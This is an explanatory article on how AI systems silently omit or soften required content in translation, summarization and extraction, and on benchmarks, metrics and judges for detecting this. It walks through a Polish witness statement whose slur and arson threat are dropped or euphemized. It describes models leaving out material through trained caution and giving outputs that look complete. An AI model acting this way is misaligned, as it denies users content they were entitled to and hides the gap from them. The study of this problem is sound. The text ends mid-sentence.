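# Detecting silent omissions and quiet sanitization in AI extraction, summarization and translation

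## What is a silent omission, and why is it harder to catch than a refusal?

A silent omission occurs when an AI system drops source content that its task required, and the output gives no sign of the gap. It can happen in any task that turns one document into another, such as extracting figures from a file, summarizing a report, translating a letter or transcribing a recording. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this work, often for people who never open the original. In sanitization, a related problem, the system keeps a passage but replaces its offensive, painful or sensitive wording with something milder that the user did not ask for, and the resulting text also looks finished.

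### One statement, four outputs

Suppose a shopkeeper gives the police a statement in Polish, and a clerk who reads no Polish asks an AI system for a full English translation. A competent human translator would produce this:

> I was locking up the shop at about ten when I heard shouting from the bus stop. Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter, and the taller one called him a filthy gypsy bastard and said he would burn his family out. Then he punched him in the face, three or four times. I think it was Dean, who used to work for me, but the light was poor. By then the boy had wet himself. I stayed inside the whole time.

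When evaluators treat a human-made version like this as correct and compare a system's output with it, they call it a reference.

The system might return a single line:

> I can't translate this text because it contains abusive language and threats.

That is an open refusal, in which the system states that it will not do all or part of the task. The clerk has no translation but knows it, and can call a human translator.

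Or the system might translate everything except part of the second sentence:

> Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter. [I have left out an insult and a threat by the taller man here.]

This is a disclosed omission. The content is gone, but the clerk knows that it is gone and where it was. Take the bracket away, tidy the join, and the result is a silent omission:

> I was locking up the shop at about ten when I heard shouting from the bus stop. Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter. Then the taller one punched him in the face, three or four times. I think it was Dean, who used to work for me, but the light was poor. By then the boy had wet himself. I stayed inside the whole time.

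Every sentence in this version matches the Polish, so it has perfect faithfulness, which means the source supports everything in the output. But its coverage is incomplete. Coverage is the share of required source content that appears in the output, which some researchers call "completeness" or "recall". A clerk working from this version would see an ordinary assault, with no hint of ethnic hatred or arson.

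*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a benchmark of what assistants leave out of everyday advice, scores the two halves of the definition separately. Graders first decide whether a critical item is absent, then whether the answer signals that something is missing. An omission counts as silent only if the answer gives no such signal.

The sanitized version keeps the second sentence and blurs it:

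> Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter, and the taller one made derogatory remarks about his background and threatened him.

A checker who asks only whether the source supports this line would have to pass it, since the man did make derogatory remarks and did threaten the boy. But the general wording leaves out the fire and the slur. Professional translation graders already treat this as an error, though they disagree about how to classify it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a standard error catalogue for listing "unjustified euphemism" under mistranslation instead of style. Netflix's subtitling rules count translation that censors creative intent as an error, using the example of a scene in which a man introduces his husband. They also forbid translations that are harsher than the original.

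### How much of the source each task requires

Whether a missing sentence is an omission depends on what the clerk asked for.

A translation or transcription must include everything in the source. The W3C MQM Community Group's catalogue, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), measures accuracy against the source, "allowing for any differences authorized by specifications". Lommel (2014) gives MQM's definition of omission as "Content present in the source is missing in the target." A quality scheme for legal translation from Transius, a research centre at the University of Geneva, lists "unjustified omission" first among its accuracy errors.

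The word "unjustified" matters because a translator must convey all the content but need not translate every word. Popov and colleagues give their annotators an example in which the English repeats "gene-environment interaction" but the Russian uses it only once. They do not count this as an error, because the repetition adds no meaning and would read badly in Russian.

Extraction requires every item that fits the request, regardless of its importance. If the clerk had asked for every threat in the statement, the correct answer would contain one item and could leave out the shop's closing time. A request for every telephone number in a file includes the takeaway's number as well as the suspect's. People can disagree about whether an item fits the request, but if it does, it belongs in the answer.

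A summary is different because it is supposed to leave things out. Summarization is the only one of the three tasks where identifying an omission requires a judgment about salience, which is how much a piece of source content matters for the purpose of the output. A duty sergeant deciding whether to send a car to the boy's home needs the arson threat but not the bus shelter. A defence lawyer needs "the light was poor" more than almost anything else on the page. Because these readers need different facts from the same statement, we have to decide who the summary is for before we can call a missing fact an omission.

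Researchers handle that judgment in different ways. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, test whether facts from a medical consultation appear in the written note. They acknowledge that this is stricter than asking whether the note is good enough, since a concise note can rightly leave facts out. *OmitEHR* (2026) learns which facts are salient from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, leave the judgment to whoever picks the fact and test only whether the summary covers it.

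### Why an absence is hard to check

A refusal leaves text that an auditor can search for and count, even across ten thousand outputs. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort refusals roughly by how one finds them. Error messages appear in the software's logs. Canned denials are recognisable because the same text comes back for clearly different requests. Refusals that the model composes afresh are harder to find, so the researchers use a second language model to recognise them, but the evidence is still in the output.

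An invented claim is also visible in the output. If the AI added to its translation that the taller man had a knife, a checker could search the Polish text for a knife and find no mention of one.

The missing threat offers no such starting point. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) shows the difference in a pair of definitions, where each term stands for a set of factual entities:

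- invented = output minus (source and reference combined)
- omitted = reference minus output

The second line needs a reference, so somebody must already have decided what belonged in the output. The source cannot simply replace the reference, because for a one-page summary of a long file, "source minus output" is nearly the whole file.

So a checker has to start from the source. Melamed's early paper, *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations*, describes this as a process of elimination, in which the checker establishes which segments of the original have a counterpart in the translation and sees what remains. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a reviewer of a list or answer key can challenge a wrong item because it is written down. To find a missing item, the reviewer must do the same work as whoever wrote the list, and may well miss the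 same things. The clerk is even worse off because they don't know Polish. Popov and colleagues observe that a reader can see when a passage has been left in the original language but has no chance of noticing one that is missing.

Silent omissions are still hard to catch when another model does the checking. Evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives such a judge no text to point at. They propose listing the facts that the source establishes and asking separately whether the output contains each one. The usual unit is the key fact, a single short statement from the source. An auditor who controls the source can also insert a planted fact, a known statement that is easy to look for in the output. *AbsenceBench* (2025) offers a possible technical reason for the difficulty. Language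 models work by attention, a mechanism that weighs each piece of the text in front of them, and missing text gives it nothing to weigh.

Not every omission is hard to catch. On a form with fixed fields, a missing date of birth leaves a blank box that anyone can see. A fact dropped from one place can also survive in another, as it would if the shopkeeper had mentioned "the threat" again at the end. Some omissions also produce false statements. Dropping "I think" and "but the light was poor" from the fourth sentence leaves "It was Dean", which the witness never claimed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists this "omission of qualifiers" as a type of hallucination, the usual term for unsupported claims by a model. The W3C MQM Community Group similarly counts it as mistranslation when a translation drops the "not" from a warning against doses above 200 mg. Comparing the remaining claim with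 the source can catch both errors.

### Why the threat might be missing

Go back to the clerk's silent version. At least five different histories could have produced exactly that text.

The model may never have received the insult and the threat. Chat assistants commonly read an uploaded Office file through an extractor, a program that pulls out the text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes how extractors can drop content that a person sees on the page. The model may also have received the words and skipped them by accident, much as Melamed's tired human translator skips a sentence or a paragraph. Text can also be lost after translation. The MQM catalogue has a separate entry for a complete translation in which a text box slid off the page during layout.

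The omission could also be ordinary shortening. The clerk asked for a full translation, but some assistants keep notes about their users and apply them later. Cahyono is concerned that an assistant may store a preference such as "keep it brief" and later apply it to questions the user did not have in mind when stating it.

An omission caused by trained caution would look the same. Developers train models to avoid producing abuse and threats, and the models may then also leave out abuse and threats they were only asked to translate. Or the model may have translated the full sentence, and a filter, a separate program that screens the model's input or output, may have cut it. Such filters often return an error or a canned message, but one that removed only that passage would leave no sign of the cut in the output.

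The last candidate is imposed censorship, where a government or other authority requires the restriction. Noels and colleagues cite Chinese rules that oblige generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They also note an indirect route, in which a model learns from text that censors have already cut. This can happen without anyone giving the developer an order.

The clerk's screen shows the same six sentences in all five cases, so evidence about the cause has to come from the extractor's output, the assistant's stored notes, the filter's logs, or further runs on altered versions of the source. Noels and colleagues call refusals "hard" censorship and selective omissions "soft" censorship, but they add in a footnote that intent is often impossible to assess and that they use the word "censorship" without implying intent. Selective omission means that a system drops one kind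 of content more often than equally salient content of another kind. This is a pattern across many outputs, so one translation cannot establish it.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

The shopkeeper's statement contains ten key facts: the locking up at about ten, the shouting, the boy pinned against the shelter, the insult, the threat, the punches, the tentative naming of Dean, the poor light, the boy wetting himself, and the witness staying inside. The silent version includes eight of them and nothing else.

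Precision is the share of statements in the output that are correct, here 8 out of 8, or 1.0. Recall is the share of required facts that the output contains, here 8 out of 10, or 0.8. For a scored output, recall and coverage are the same thing. F1 combines the two by doubling the number of matches and dividing by the size of both lists together:

F1 = (2 × 8) / (8 + 10) = 0.89

A worse translation with six of the ten facts and two inventions would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 12/18, or 0.67. F1 is lower than the plain average whenever precision and recall differ. An output consisting only of "Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.1, so the plain average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18. Chen and colleagues give the general rule that F1 can never exceed twice the lower of the two scores.

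None of these numbers shows which facts are missing. A translation that omitted the closing time and the shouting but kept the insult and the threat would also score 0.8 on recall and 0.89 on F1. Some researchers therefore weight facts by salience, which again raises the question of who decides which facts matter most.

Recall and precision have a second meaning when applied to a detector, a tool that flags suspect outputs. Its recall is the share of real omissions that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and AUROC measures how well those scores rank outputs with omissions above those without. Suppose a detector gives two incomplete translations suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three complete ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an incomplete translation with a complete one, and the incomplete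 one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here an omission is the "positive" case, the one the detector looks for, and Karkehabadi and colleagues set up their scores the same way.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of incomplete translations and wrongly flags 10% of complete ones. If half of all translations are incomplete, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 90%. If only 20 in 1,000 are incomplete, it raises 18 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so a human translator who checked every flagged translation would find a real gap in only about 16% of them. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it measures how well the detector ranks incomplete translations above complete ones, regardless of how common each is.

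## How is the completeness of a summary scored?

To score a summary for completeness, an evaluator splits the source, or a human-written reference, into key facts and weights each one by importance. The evaluator then judges which facts appear in the summary and divides their total weight by the total weight of all the facts on the list. Leaving out a fact that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score, however important the fact is.

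### From the Pyramid method to FineSurE

The approach goes back to the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004. Several people summarize the same document, and annotators mark each separate fact in those summaries. A fact's weight is the number of people who included it, so a fact that all of four writers mention weighs 4. Usually few facts have the highest weight and many have the lowest, which is why the method is called a pyramid. To score a system's summary, the annotators add up the weights of the facts it contains and divide by the highest total that a summary with the same number of facts could reach.

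This is a practical way to judge salience, since a fact counts as important if several people independently chose to keep it. But the method needs several human summaries of every document, and people have to do all the marking by hand.

*FineSurE*, which Hwanjun Song and colleagues published in 2024, uses an LLM judge. The judge receives a list of key facts and the numbered sentences of a summary, and reports which sentences, if any, convey each fact. Coverage is the share of key facts with at least one matching sentence. The same matches give a conciseness score, the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact. FineSurE made it practical to score thousands of summaries, but it dropped the Pyramid method's weights and counted every key fact equally.

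### What the weights change

Suppose that a summary of the shopkeeper's statement, like the silent translation, keeps eight of the ten key facts and drops the insult and the arson threat. If every fact counts equally, its coverage is again 80%. Now let the duty sergeant set the weights. The sergeant gives the insult and the threat 5 each, because they decide whether this is a hate crime and whether the boy's family needs protection tonight, and gives the other eight facts 1 each. The total available is (2 × 5) + (8 × 1) = 18, and the summary contains only the eight light facts:

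weighted coverage = 8 / 18 = 44%

A defence lawyer would give a weight of 5 to the tentative naming of Dean and to the poor light. The summary keeps both facts, so for the lawyer it scores (2 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 18, or 89%. The Pyramid method would also adjust for length by comparing the summary with the best possible one containing the same number of facts. For the sergeant, the best eight-fact summary contains both facts weighted 5 and six weighted 1, for a total of 16, so the actual summary scores 8/16, or 50%.

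Language models set these weights inconsistently without help. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how serious it would be to omit particular details from a medical note, the models' Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written grading rubric, but that comparison also used a different pair of models and a different set of details. The medical benchmark *OmitEHR* learns salience from older human-written summaries instead of asking a model to grade it.

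Averaging also makes a single omission hard to detect when the list of facts is long. Fox and colleagues checked about 38 facts per consultation. Complete notes had an average coverage of 0.953 and notes with one known omission averaged 0.929, so the two groups were hard to separate by score. With 2.1% of complete notes wrongly flagged, the best cut-off caught only 7.6% of the faulty ones. Fox and colleagues then used the same fact-by-fact verdicts to flag any note missing a fact graded critical. This rule caught 20.6% of the faulty notes at the same false-alarm rate. They devised it after seeing these results, but it performed similarly on a larger set, catching 24.6% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. An average is useful for comparing two systems over thousands of documents, but it is a poor way to decide whether a single document is safe to act on.

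### OmniCSEval and its completeness results

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied key-fact scoring to 1,800 conversations and 28 models, compared with 75 conversations and six models in MSumBench, a 2025 predecessor. The models were released between June 2024 and November 2025. The new benchmark, OmniCSEval, draws equal numbers of conversations from six settings, including everyday chats, medical consultations, film and television scripts, and meetings. The longest conversations run to 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Every model received the same instruction, "Summarize the above conversation".

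The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro extract candidate key facts from each conversation and then review its own list. Facts that passed this review went straight onto the final list. Four of the researchers, working in pairs, checked the 4,759 facts that Gemini had rejected and restored the 1,659 they agreed were key. The final list has 27,631 facts, about 15 per conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared each fact with each summary. Coverage was the share of the listed facts that at least one summary sentence supported, and the formula didn't weight facts or adjust for length.

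Overall coverage ran from 42.2% to 81.7%. Faithfulness, which the researchers measured separately, ran only from 91.0% to 96.4%. The contrast is sharpest in meetings:

| Model | Coverage, all settings | Coverage, meetings | Faithfulness, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.7% | 67.9% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73.0% | 62.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 61.6% | 97.7% |
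| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 36.5% | 97.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 42.2% | 19.2% | 96.9% |

GPT-4o's meeting summaries were almost entirely accurate but left out nearly two thirds of the key facts. A reader who checked only for errors would have judged them about as good as GPT-5's.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, covered more key facts than similar models that do not. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B covered 68.9% of key facts, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version, but it was slightly less faithful (93.9% against 95.3%). Longer reasoning did not reliably increase coverage further, since some of the models that wrote the most reasoning had lower coverage than GPT-5.

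These figures do not mean that GPT-5 silently omits 18% of what matters. The instruction named no reader, purpose or length, so some of the missing facts were left out through ordinary shortening. The score also treats disclosed and silent omissions alike, so a summary that ends "this leaves out the budget discussion" gets no credit for the warning.

### Whether the answer key is itself complete

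The matching step in OmniCSEval looks sound. Zhou and colleagues had graduate students judge whether a summary contained a key fact, for 1,871 fact-summary pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts closely matched theirs, with an F1 of 0.958 averaged over the "present" and "absent" verdicts. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with two other judge models hardly changed the ranking of the 28 systems.

The list of key facts deserves more suspicion. About 94% of the facts entered it without a human decision, and the reviewers saw only those that Gemini had extracted and then rejected, so they could not restore a fact that Gemini never extracted. Chen and colleagues examined 43,227 scored items from a working system that used model-written answer keys, and found missing entries in the keys ten times as often as wrong ones. The ratio is rough because the counts rely on a model's judgment. If key-fact lists also tend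 to leave things out, a summary that omitted the same fact as the list would still get full marks.

Fox and colleagues report more encouraging results. They wrote fact lists for a set of scripted medical consultations, then had a model extract the facts without seeing those lists. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts, although this excludes three of the 30 extractions, which failed a quality check. Scripted consultations are also much shorter and tidier than a council meeting with eight speakers.

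Taking the key facts from a human-written reference does not remove the problem. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the collection with more errors, over half of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. A system that correctly recorded a fact the clinician had left out would get no credit for it, and could appear to have made it up.

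### Why faithfulness scores miss omissions

A faithfulness score works like precision. It is the share of the summary's statements that the source supports, so it doesn't count missing facts. If a summary has ten statements and all are correct, deleting four of them leaves its score at 100%. If one of the ten is wrong, deleting it along with four correct statements raises the score from 90% to 100%. Tuning a system only for faithfulness therefore rewards leaving out anything difficult. Karkehabadi and colleagues make the same criticism of several widely used factuality metrics, which start from the system's output.

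Fox and colleagues measured the effect by making a faulty copy of each medical note and counting how often an LLM judge scored the copy below the original. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. A judge asked only whether the transcript supported the note got 0.875 when the faulty copy had added or altered content, but 0.500 when the copy was missing a fact.

### Lost qualifiers

A summary can keep a finding but omit the words that limit it. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced relapses in adults under 40 over six months, and the summary reads "The drug reduces relapses". If the evaluator's list of key facts contains only "the drug reduced relapses", the summary gets full marks for coverage. A lenient faithfulness judge would pass it too. The coverage score drops only if the evaluator listed the age and time limits as separate key facts.

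Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee studied this kind of loss in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked whether each summary stated the results more broadly than its source. Most models made broader claims than the source. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

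The study is best known for comparing models with human experts, and it found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralizing. People often report this as "five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If experts overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in about 55%, or nearly three times as often.

An instruction to be accurate and faithful roughly doubled the overgeneralization, according to *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online guide to AI summaries that discusses the study. The guide suggests that a system designed to produce clean summaries may treat long, heavily qualified sentences as clutter. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the instruction would increase the effect. The guide recommends having the model quote every caveat, dissent and figure from the source before writing,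 then mark which ones it dropped. This would disclose omissions that would otherwise be silent, but the guide gives no test results.

Human writers drop qualifiers too. Fox and colleagues audited clinician-written notes and found one that turned the spoken "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

### Asking a model what is missing

Because building a list of key facts takes work, many evaluators instead give an LLM judge the source and the output and ask whether anything important is missing. This method works only if the judge can detect omissions.

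*AbsenceBench*, which Harvey Fu and colleagues released in June 2025, tests the simplest version of that skill. The model receives a complete original and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and has to list what is missing. The 4,302 items are drawn from poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The two texts together average about 5,000 tokens. The task requires no judgment about salience, and a simple program that compares the texts line by line would get everything right.

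The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. (The abstracts of both the paper and its later conference version, *Absence Bench*, instead cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69.6%.) Gemini scored 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40%.

Added text was far easier to find than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On missing lines, the same models scored 30.2% to 73.5% on poems and 29.0% to 35.7% on code. The comparison is a little unfair because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or code file even to a reader who had never seen the original.

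The models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because heavy deletion tends to remove several lines in a row, so a model that has found the first can keep copying from the original until the two texts match again. The way F1 is calculated may also contribute. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists five others. With 50 lines missing, its F1 is 80/95, or 0.84. With ten missing, it is 16/23, or 0.70. Whatever the cause, real omissions are often a single sentence in a long document, which is the harder case.

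### How far the weakness persists in 2026

The models tested in AbsenceBench date from early 2025 or earlier, and published scores for their successors are scarce. In June 2026, the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its top four places.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the task in May 2026 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on legal contracts, code changes and school mathematics problems. They also fixed the comparison with added text by inserting lines that suited each type of document. On code, all three models found almost all of the insertions. Finding missing lines remained clearly harder, and the researchers describe that task as "far from ceiling". GPT-5.2 did best in most conditions. Reasoning consistently improved its results on contracts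 but did not consistently improve Gemini's.

Tong and colleagues focused on damaged text, such as scans with stray spaces inside words. Missing lines were harder to find in moderately damaged text than in clean text or text with a space between every letter. An organisation that feeds scanned files to an LLM judge may therefore get worse results than a benchmark on clean text suggests.

Models that can run code can easily bypass AbsenceBench by calling an ordinary file-comparison program. That would not help with a summary, because hardly any of its lines match the source.

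Fox and colleagues tested this harder case in August 2026. Their benchmark contains 500 pairs of medical notes. In 298 pairs the faulty note lacks a known fact, and in the other 202 it has something added or altered. They tried eight LLM judge designs, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. On a scale where 0.5 is again a coin flip, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

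Those scores come from comparing a note that has omissions with a complete version of the same note, which nobody has in practice. Given a single note, none of the eight designs was usable. The design that flagged notes most often caught 42% of those with omissions, but it also flagged 32% of complete notes. Mentioning completeness in the prompt mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, whether or not it was complete. An automated search for a better prompt found none that worked under the same requirement that the judge answer without reasoning first.

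A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same imbalance but did better on single notes, so some of the weakness depends on the model. It caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged no more than 3.6% of complete ones. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, but they did about as poorly on factual errors.

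The fact-by-fact check that Fox and colleagues propose helped most, using a list that a model drew up before it saw the note. It scored 0.786 on omissions on a held-out set, where the best of the eight ordinary designs reached at most 0.649. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the benchmark itself was built from fact lists. But a cruder checker with different prompts and its own fact list reached 0.801 on the same notes.

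The most sensitive method tested used a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them, and let it reason. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. When the missing fact also appeared in another part of the note, it caught only 7%. These results are for judges available in August 2026.

### Testing the attention explanation

To test whether models miss gaps because attention has nothing to weigh there, Fu and colleagues marked each gap in the copy with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. Across three models, F1 rose by about 16 percentage points on average, a relative gain of 35.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, went from 66.9% to 83.3% with the "missing line" marker.

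The result fits the hypothesis but does not isolate attention as the cause. Markers show how many gaps there are and where to look, which would help a human proofreader too.

Giving the judge a list of the facts to look for fixes only part of the problem, which suggests that the lack of text to attend to is not the only cause. When Fox and colleagues put such a list in the judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the judge's result on omissions rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.786 when the judge had to give a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact. Fox and colleagues estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. Giving the judge room to reason also helped, raising its result from 0.570 to 0.670 without a list and to 0.699 with one, still well below the result with separate verdicts.

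Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a task with no missing text. They showed models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". When the models judged the words one at a time, their F1 was between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on model size. When they had to write out all the matching words at once, it was between 0.26 and 0.48. Every word was in the prompt, so trouble attending to missing text cannot explain the gap. Reasoning cut the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1.

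Both results suggest that much of the weakness comes from answering about every item at once. A reasoning model can go through the items one by one, and Fu and colleagues suspect that this happened in their tests, where reasoning models often wrote several times more text than the document contained. None of these experiments examined a model's internal workings, so attention may still be part of the cause.

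Reasoning closed the gap in Chen and colleagues' word task because the prompt contained a short rule that the model could apply to each word. They also asked models to write tests for computer programs from a prose description, a task with no such rule. Reasoning narrowed the gap on that task for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1. Deciding what a summary should contain is closer to the second task, since no short rule can specify which facts a particular reader will need.

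## Can omissions be found when there is no correct summary to compare with?

When a hospital uses a language model to write discharge summaries, it has no correct summaries to check them against. A detector has to find omissions using only the patient's record and the model's summary. Researchers call this "reference-free" detection. Much of this research comes from medicine, where a record can be hundreds of sentences long and hospital archives hold many summaries written by clinicians.

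### Two judgments about every sentence

Without a reference summary, a detector must check each source sentence and count it as an omission only if it is important and the summary does not cover it.

Judging only coverage (whether the summary includes a sentence's content) or only salience (whether that content is important) produces mostly false alarms. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label 826 sentences from 15 doctor-patient conversations. GPT-5 marked 452 sentences as missing from the AI-written notes and 183 as important, but only 27 as both. A tool that measured only coverage would therefore flag about 17 sentences for every important omission, and one that measured only salience about seven.

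Clinicians also find it harder to judge whether content is both important and missing than to judge either alone. When two clinicians labelled the same sentences, their F1 agreement was 0.91 on importance and 0.93 on missing content, but only 0.72 on omissions. Omissions are rare, so a few disagreements about importance or missing content change much of the list. Because the clinicians disagree, no detector can match both perfectly.

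### Looking for gaps in meaning

EmbedKDECheck, which Achir Oukelmoun and colleagues presented in 2025, focuses on coverage. It turns pieces of the source and the summary into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses kernel density estimation to measure how densely the summary's embeddings cluster around each piece of the source. Where the density is low, nothing in the summary is close in meaning to that piece, and the method flags it as a possible omission.

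This method takes little compute, but as *OmitEHR* points out, it doesn't measure clinical importance. If a summary of the shopkeeper's statement left out both the closing time and the arson threat, both could get the same low score. The method would probably also miss softened wording, since "threatened him" is fairly close in meaning to "said he would burn his family out".

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested an English adaptation of EmbedKDECheck and got an AUROC of 0.501, which is no better than guessing. Their test was hard for this method because each faulty summary differed from a complete one by only a phrase, such as "a large share" instead of "nearly three quarters", which leaves no obvious gap on the map. The method might still be able to find a missing paragraph.

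### Weighing facts by their effect on a diagnosis

In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) judge a fact's importance by what the summary is for. Doctors use the patient's history to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. An omission matters if it could change that list.

In the main tests, GPT-4 carries out every step. It extracts a list of facts from the conversation and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses. It then compares the facts with the written note, and counts a fact as omitted even if only part of it is missing, such as "severe" from "severe pain". An omitted fact gets a penalty of 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise.

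In one example, Stephanie is a 49-year-old with fatigue and dizziness. Her note left out her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three lesser details (0.1 each), including a trip to the mountains in Vermont, for a total of 1.8. The trip might be critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry.

To protect facts of that kind, MED-OMIT adds a penalty for uniqueness. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis according to the bodily process they point to, and every fact in a group of size |S| gets 1/|S|. Fever, headache and chills might get a third each, because the other two would still suggest inflammation if one went missing. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a Listeria infection, it gets 1, although lettuce would normally count as trivia. The score for the whole note is:

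score = sum, over all omitted facts, of the fact's largest penalty

Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. They saw some of GPT-4's answers already filled in, which may have raised the agreement. ROUGE and BERTScore, two standard measures of how closely a text resembles a human-written one, were little help. Schumacher and colleagues found that neither correlated significantly with MED-OMIT for notes that GPT-4 wrote.

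The weights did little to distinguish the systems. GPT-4 omitted an average of 3.7 facts per note and Llama 2 omitted 9.8, but the average penalty per omitted fact was close to 0.65 for all eight models tested. The weaker models therefore left out more facts, but the facts they left out were no more important on average. Weights are still useful within a single note, where they can show a doctor which omission to look at first.

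GPT-4 may fail to name the right disease. A fact that is the only clue to that disease would then get no uniqueness penalty for it and might be treated as trivial.

### Setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A hospital that scores omissions has to decide which scores should trigger a review. CARE, a system from Stanford University and Google DeepMind, is designed to make that decision. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage, and CARE averages the ratings. It flags a sentence for the clinician if the scores for importance and missing content both reach their separate thresholds.

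Low thresholds flag nearly the whole record, and high ones miss omissions. Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on test data. When Bedi and colleagues did that, the thresholds missed between 27% and 48% of omissions on four of their five document collections.

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold so that the average error stays below a chosen limit. It uses calibration documents, for which the right answers are already known. The user defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each document and sets a limit, α, on the expected loss. The method then picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies:

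(total loss on the n calibration documents + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 accounts for the possibility that the next document has the worst possible loss. For example, with 99 calibration documents and a limit of 0.15, the total loss on the calibration documents can be at most 14. This guarantees that the expected loss on the next document is at most α, however poor the underlying scores are, provided two conditions hold. Flagging more sentences must never increase the loss, and the next document must be exchangeable with the calibration documents, which roughly means that it comes from the same population and its place in the sequence doesn't matter.

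CARE uses this rule only for invented claims. The loss is 1 if a summary contains any unsupported sentence that CARE failed to flag, so the rule limits the probability of missing one. The rule adjusts a single threshold, but detecting omissions requires two, one for importance and one for coverage. Bedi and colleagues tried calibrating only the importance threshold and then adding an uncalibrated coverage threshold. The average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit.

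For omissions, CARE therefore uses a related procedure called Learn Then Test. The loss is now the share of a document's true omissions that CARE leaves unflagged, or 0 if the document has none. CARE tests 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the loosest. For each pair, it calculates how likely calibration results this good would be if the true average loss were above 15%, and the pair passes if that probability is 5% or less. CARE stops at the first failure and uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. It can approve a pair whose true average loss is above 15% only if the first such pair in the sequence passes by luck, which has a probability of at most 5%.

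The guarantee for omissions is that, with at least 95% probability over the draw of calibration documents, the average share of true omissions left unflagged across the whole population of such documents is at most 15%. Hospitals can choose other values for both percentages. With 95% and 15%, they need at least 19 calibration documents, because with fewer, even a perfect calibration result could be luck.

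CARE met its target on average in all five collections:

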